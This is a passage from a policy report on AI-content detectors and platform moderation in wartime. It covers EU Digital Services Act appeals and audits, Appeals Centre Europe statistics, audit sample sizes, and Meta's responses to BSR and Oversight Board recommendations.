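The clearest warning sign is that an operator has started using a detector for a new purpose without testing its error rates again. Before relying on a detector for new material, the operator should test it on a sample of that material and set the threshold according to what will happen to the people the detector flags. In an emergency the test may have to wait a few weeks, and until it is done, a person should check each flag before anyone acts on it.

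When a detector is extended to a new purpose, someone who doesn't benefit from the extension should approve it. Ministers are poorly placed to decide alone whether a team that answers to them may record criticism of their own policies. The policy of the National Security Online Information Team, which succeeded the Counter Disinformation Unit, requires ministerial agreement for sustained monitoring and forbids repeatedly targeting individuals. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) argues that the team's remit is still almost unlimited. Ministers narrowed that remit to national security in October 2023, and the government that took office in July 2024 widened it to include public safety. Adler's *The Ministry of Truth?* cites a Telegraph report that the team flagged "concerning narratives" to TikTok during riots that summer. Ministerial approval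 is therefore a weak limit if each new government can choose a broader purpose.

The public also needs to know about the new use, and people named in a file should be told once this would no longer endanger an investigation. Deleting personal data quickly doesn't remove the need for either disclosure. The successor team keeps less data, which protects privacy, but Big Brother Watch points out that this also makes people less likely to discover that the team recorded them.

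Finally, an extension should expire on a fixed date unless the operator can show that it still works and is still needed. ICE's licences have an end date, but five years is too long to wait for a review.

By these standards, monitoring claims that led people to damage phone masts was a justified extension, provided someone checked the flags. Recording a parliamentary petition as possible disinformation was function creep, because it did not serve the unit's stated purpose. Watching for threats to health officials had a good purpose, but judging whether it was justified requires testing how often the system wrongly flagged anger as a threat.

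## What appeals and audits have achieved and what is proposed

People can contest a flag only if they learn about it. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user usually finds out and can appeal to the platform. After that, users of Meta's platforms can ask the Oversight Board to take the case. Users in the European Union can also go to an independent dispute settlement body.

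### Appeals to the platform

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes the internal appeal a legal right in the EU. Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops its author from earning money, or suspends an account. The reasons must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, and whether software found the post or made the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge and bars the platform from deciding a complaint by automated means alone. That rule forbids what Meta did in the Al-Shifa case, where its classifiers rejected the appeal.

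The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. These decisions cover every kind of rule, from nudity to fraud, so the figure doesn't show how often appeals over misinformation succeed. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, so in practice the Act mostly helps people hold companies to their own rules.

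These rights may not cover labels. A fact-checker's "False" rating on Facebook reduces a post's reach, so the person who posted it can complain that its visibility was restricted. Meta's High Risk AI label does not demote the post, but it can trigger a pop-up when someone tries to share it, which the Oversight Board notes may reduce its reach indirectly. Someone whose real photograph wrongly received that label could argue that the pop-up restricts its visibility. A platform could disagree, since the Act's list of decisions does not mention labels.

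### Review from outside the company

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promises to comply with one such ruling within seven days and to act on identical posts in the same context where it can. But the Board takes few cases, and each takes months. The campaigner case took three months from selection to decision. The Haifa ruling came almost nine months after the video appeared, when Meta had already removed the page and there was no post left to label. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a faster procedure for posts with urgent real-world consequences, but even a decision within weeks would come after most of the audience had seen the video.

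Article 21 of the Act lets users in the EU take a dispute to a settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind it. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its remit. The centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. Since March 2026 it has also accepted disputes about demotion and warning screens, measures that matter more for misinformation than removal does.

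Users pay nothing, but the centre charges the social media companies a fee for each case (RTÉ, 2025), so it has a financial interest in attracting disputes. It is also linked to Meta, one of the companies it judges. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that the centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Meta-funded Oversight Board. These facts don't show that its decisions are wrong, but they are reasons to let outsiders check a sample of them.

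In March 2026 a media development organisation, International Media Support, brought the centre a TikTok video about the war in Ukraine. Someone had taken footage of a real newsreader, added an artificial voice talking about Russian missile launches, and matched the newsreader's lips to it. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content and should come down, but it was still online in mid-April.

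### What reversal rates leave out

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 600. The reversal rate is 60%. If the appeal decisions were all correct, the share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,000. If a random sample then showed that 5% of the unappealed removals were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 5.6%. This would be far below the reversal rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

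Appeals Centre Europe's results vary widely depending on how its default decisions are counted. It made about 10,300 decisions in the year. After examining the content, it upheld the platform in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. In the other 7,378, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Users therefore won 88% of all cases, but the centre found the platform wrong in only 17% of all cases, or 59% of those it could examine. None of these percentages is an error rate, and the same caution applies to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), which announced that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions had overturned the platform.

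The 59% also depends on who complained. Nearly half of the examined cases concerned posts that the platform had left up after users reported them as hate speech, and many of these cases came from campaign groups. For misinformation, the centre overturned 96 of 310 decisions to leave a post up and none of 12 removals, or 30% overall, so the 59% is nearly double the rate for misinformation. The 30% reflects whether the platform followed its own policy and does not measure how well its software recognises falsehoods.

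The default decisions have little practical value. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were within the centre's remit, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of the cases it had decided by the end of March. In some of the others, platforms said they could not find the content. When the content is missing, the user gets a ruling made without examining the evidence, and the platform is free to ignore it. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025), a law firm's guide to the procedure, describes practical difficulties platforms face in meeting the duty of good faith, so some of the failures may occur because the system is new and does not yet work well.

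### People who have no appeal

All these routes start from a platform's decision. Suppose a stranger runs a photographer's picture of an air strike through a vendor's detector and posts a screenshot that gives the picture a 97% chance of being AI-made. No platform has restricted the photographer, who may not have an account on the site where the screenshot was posted. The vendor does not publish users' posts, so the Act's rules for online platforms do not apply to its detector.

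In the EU, the photographer could report the screenshot as misinformation and, if the platform left it up, appeal to a settlement body. At best, the platform would remove one post, and the detector would still return the same result to the next person who checked the image. The photographer could write to the vendor, but Hive did not answer NewsGuard's emails about the Netanyahu video, and Google's vulnerability programme rejected Berg's complaint about his own photograph. A defamation case would be slow and expensive, and an American court might treat a detector's score as protected opinion, as one did with NewsGuard's ratings.

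The options for appeal also depend on where the user is. A photographer in Gaza or Tehran cannot use the European procedure and, on platforms Meta doesn't own, may have only the platform's own appeal process. Saeed Ismail could not have appealed against the accusations that he was AI-generated, because they came from other users.

### What European law adds to the public record

Appeals reveal individual mistakes, while an audit can show how often a system makes them. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on their automated moderation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language.

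This is the closest thing to a legal duty to publish error rates, but it has two weaknesses in wartime. It requires figures for official EU languages, which do not include Arabic, Hebrew, Farsi, Russian or Ukrainian. The Act also does not say how to calculate the indicators. A platform that counted only successful appeals as errors would report an error rate of 0.6% in the earlier example, even if the real rate were nine times as high.

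Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess at least once a year how their services, including their moderation systems, may harm fundamental rights, elections or public security, and to reduce those risks. The Act suggests carrying out settlement bodies' decisions as one way to do so. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three campaign groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

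Lawmakers added Article 36, according to the European Parliament, because of Russia's aggression in Ukraine and the manipulation of online information that came with it. If a crisis seriously threatens public security or health in the EU, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess their part in it and take proportionate measures, which each platform chooses. The measures can last three months and be extended once by up to three more, and the Commission must publish its decision. Meta's own crisis designation for Israel, by contrast, lasted at least 20 months. However, a war in the Middle East might not count as a crisis under Article 36, because the crisis must threaten the EU.

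Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large platform has complied with the Act. The platform pays the auditor, though the Act restricts other business between them. The audit can establish that the company published its error indicators and assessed its risks. The auditor does not have to test the detector on a fresh sample of posts, so a company could pass with an inaccurate detector if it had described it honestly.

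Article 40 could give outsiders the data that posting test images cannot provide. It lets researchers approved by a regulator demand a platform's internal data to study risks in the EU, and this could include a classifier's scores on a random sample of posts. The platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A study of Farsi posts would also need to show some connection with risks in the EU.

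### How many posts an audit has to check

An audit's sample size depends on the rate it wants to measure and the margin of error it can accept. For a rate *p*, a margin *d* and the usual 95% confidence level, it needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Reviewers have to check 683 flagged items to measure a precision of about 80% to within 3 percentage points. They need about 9,500 authentic items to measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 points. The second margin must be much narrower because a 3-point margin could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%, which would affect four times as many innocent users.

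These sample sizes are for a single language. At ten minutes per check, one person would need about three weeks to complete the smaller sample and about 40 weeks to complete the larger one. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take roughly 16,000 checks for precision and 228,000 for the false positive rate. If an auditor knows the precision in each of two languages to within 3 percentage points, they know the difference between them only to within about 4.

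A platform can measure its false positive rate far more cheaply than outsiders can, because it knows how many posts it examined and flagged and so needs only the smaller sample. Suppose it examined a million posts in one language and flagged 20,000. If a check of 683 flags gives a precision of 80%, plus or minus 3 points, then between 3,400 and 4,600 flags were wrong. Nearly all of the million posts are authentic, so the false positive rate is between about 0.35% and 0.47%. This weakens any claim that measuring false positives by language would cost too much.

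Missed fakes are harder to count. If 0.4% of the posts the detector passed were fake, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four fakes. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 15,000 posts.

The formula assumes that reviewers can tell whether each flag was correct. They need to know the dialect, and they should not see the classifier's score, because they might defer to it. In a war, some footage will be impossible to verify. If reviewers could not settle 68 of the 683 flags, precision could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide, even before sampling error. An audit should report those items separately instead of counting them as correct. It would also need repeating after each major change to the detection system. Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems for enforcement in 2026, so error rates from the older classifiers may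 no longer hold.

### What BSR's recommendations changed

BSR made 21 recommendations after reviewing Meta's conduct in May 2021. In its final update, Meta (2025) says that it fully implemented 16, is still working on one and will take no further action on four. "Fully" is too strong, because Meta counts a recommendation as complete even if it only partly did what it had promised, and in some cases it had promised to implement only part of BSR's advice. Meta had also done four of the 16 before the review.

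In November 2024 Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. This addresses one of the main causes of error that BSR suspected. Meta expects the system to reduce mistakes but has not published error rates from before and after the change. The system helps only with posts that human moderators review.

Meta also relaxed its rules on dangerous organisations (Meta, 2024). It replaced its ban on "praise" of listed groups with a narrower ban on "glorification", allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights, and stopped giving users a strike for some unclear references. These changes should make it easier for Palestinians to discuss the groups that govern them, and should reduce the damage to a user's account when a classifier misjudges an ambiguous post.

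Meta dropped the recommendation to tell users more specifically how a post broke the rules when it applies a strike. It says that it already does this in the vast majority of cases and that other work has higher priority. However, it had earlier considered more detailed messages for its rules on dangerous organisations, which carry heavy penalties. Users who are told only that a post "supported terrorism" have to guess which word or image triggered the classifier, which makes it hard to write a useful appeal.

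Meta also abandoned plans to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources. This work would have supplied some of the base rates that BSR lacked. Under the recommendation still in progress, Meta would publish how many removal requests it gets from governments, including those from Israel's state attorney. Meta accepted the recommendation in 2022 and blames the delay on the many forms such requests take.

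### What Meta did with the Oversight Board's advice

The Board can order Meta to restore or label a post, but its wider recommendations are only advice. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, says Meta has implemented 75% of the recommendations in full or in part since 2021. Mansour co-chairs the Board, which has an interest in showing results. Meta answered the seven Haifa recommendations on 8 May 2026.

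| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Create separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Find dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already does so, according to Meta |
| Show Content Credentials clearly wherever they exist | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI-made images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Attach provenance data and watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
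| Apply the High Risk labels far more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |

Meta supports its claim about crises by citing lists of harmful claims that its staff and outside experts prepare before critical events. These lists could help in an election, where many false claims are predictable. They are unlikely to have included a claim about ruins in Haifa two days after a surprise attack. Mansour makes a similar objection.

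To meet the Board's test of success for detection tools, Meta would have to publish their performance by language and country, and by whether the crisis protocol was active, for comparable periods before and after the change. These figures would be the first public measurement of how well a platform's AI detection works in a war. If Meta introduced new tools without publishing them, outsiders could not tell whether the tools were better.

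Meta can spend years "assessing feasibility" after the Oversight Board makes a recommendation. In a 2021 case, the Board asked Meta to prioritize appeals for human review when they rely on an exception to its rules. Meta was still assessing this at the end of 2025. If Meta had adopted the recommendation promptly, a person might have read the appeal over the Al-Shifa video, which qualified for such an exception.

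According to the same progress report, Meta is building a system to measure how precisely it enforces its rules. It has not published results by language. Meta says it can now track key figures on wrongful removals and will decide how to share them after checking the data. It has reviewed whether the training data for its terrorist video classifiers covers enough languages, dialects and conflicts, but will share the details only with the Board, in confidence. Meta also describes a shift from automated detection towards user reports, which should reduce false positives. However, user reports did not help with the Haifa video, and organised groups can abuse them.

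WITNESS doubts that Meta will follow the Haifa recommendations, and cites the company's response to a 2024 ruling on sexual AI images of women made without their consent. Meta lists two recommendations from that case as complete, including one to move a ban into a different set of rules. Meta did not expect to move the ban and instead clarified the wording of the other rules. This counts as implementation only if the Board cared about the ban's effect rather than its location. The 75% figure includes such judgments.

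### Publishing thresholds and crisis settings

Platforms could announce when they make a detector stricter, for which languages and until what date. This would take little extra work, since the company has to record the change anyway. Companies object that people who know the threshold will adjust their fakes to stay just below it. That risk is real when outsiders can test a score repeatedly, but much smaller when a company announces only that its classifier for Arabic posts will be stricter for 90 days. The company could publish the exact threshold once the stricter setting has expired.

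The public would also learn little from a raw threshold unless the scores were calibrated, so the company should publish the precision it expects at the new setting and, later, the precision it measured. If the war continues past the end date, the company could keep people protected by renewing the setting after checking a new sample. Meta resists fixed rules of this kind. In 2025 it rejected proposed criteria that would automatically activate its crisis protocol, arguing that it needs flexibility.

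Publishing error rates by language costs more because reviewers who know each dialect must be paid. A company of Meta's size can afford the 683 checks per language, but a small platform could struggle to, and might reasonably cover only its largest languages and those of countries at war. The more serious objection is that readers will take every gap between languages as bias, even where different base rates explain it. Publishing the estimated base rate beside the two error rates would let readers check whether base rates explain a gap.

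### Keeping removed evidence

After years of consultation, Meta now lets international courts and similar bodies ask it to keep data relevant to their investigations for longer. This is useful progress on BSR's recommendation, but a court can ask only after an investigation begins, and Meta may have deleted relevant videos by then. The archive that Human Rights Watch asked for would keep potential evidence before any investigation begins.

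Storing removed war footage would probably cost the company less than securing the archive and answering legal demands from many countries. The main objection is still the risk to the privacy of victims and witnesses. One compromise would be to keep automatically removed footage for a fixed period, such as two years, and release it only on a court's order. Some evidence would still be lost, because investigations often start later than that.

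### Correcting vendors and letting them decline to answer

A vendor could keep a public list of verdicts it has withdrawn, with a digital fingerprint of each file. If someone later uploaded the same picture or a close copy, the tool would show the correction instead of a new score. The matching technology already exists, so the main expense would be staff to examine complaints. Vendors may fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and governments could press them to withdraw correct verdicts. Vendors should therefore also publish the evidence for each correction.

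A correction on the vendor's site will not reach most people who saw the original screenshot, but it would give the photographer something to cite and stop the tool from repeating the mistake. Platforms also neglect such corrections. Meta decided against building a tool to correct notices that had cited the wrong rule to users, because it found such mistakes infrequent.

Vendors could prevent some errors by having their detectors return "inconclusive" more often. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 authentic images, 40 of them badly compressed, and correctly passes another 200 compressed images. If it returned "inconclusive" for all compressed images, its wrong flags would fall from 50 to 10, but 240 images would get no verdict. In a war, where most footage is compressed, the detector might seldom give a verdict. That would inconvenience newsrooms and hurt sales, but it would be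 better than wrongly labeling a picture of a dead child "fake".

Uncertain answers can also make fakes more believable, as they did in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, and a partisan could cite "inconclusive" as a reason to doubt a real picture. Both problems would be less likely if the tool gave a short reason, such as "too compressed to judge". Vendors should also report how often their tools decline to answer, because otherwise a tool that refused all the difficult images could advertise 99% accuracy.

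### Provenance data and realistic tests

Detectors would matter less if more files carried a reliable record of their origin. The Oversight Board wants Meta to attach Content Credentials to everything its AI tools make and to show users any credentials a file already has. Phone makers, editing software and messaging apps would also have to preserve the data, so this is the most expensive proposal to carry out fully, and no single company can do it alone.

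The main danger of content credentials is that people will start to treat their absence as a sign of fakery. A real video may lack them because the witness had an old phone, sent the video through an app that strips the data, or removed the data to avoid arrest. These witnesses' pictures most need protection from false accusations. Platforms can reduce the risk by displaying credentials when they exist and never marking their absence as suspicious.

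Buyers need better evidence about which detector to trust for files without credentials. WITNESS's TRIED benchmark evaluates detection tools under real-world conditions. A newsroom or platform could refuse to buy a tool that had not been tested this way on compressed footage, screenshots and the languages the buyer works in. Someone would have to keep collecting new images of certain origin, because vendors will tune their models to any fixed set and generators keep changing. Nobody can force vendors to take part, and the free detectors whose results people share as screenshots have no large customer to demand testing.
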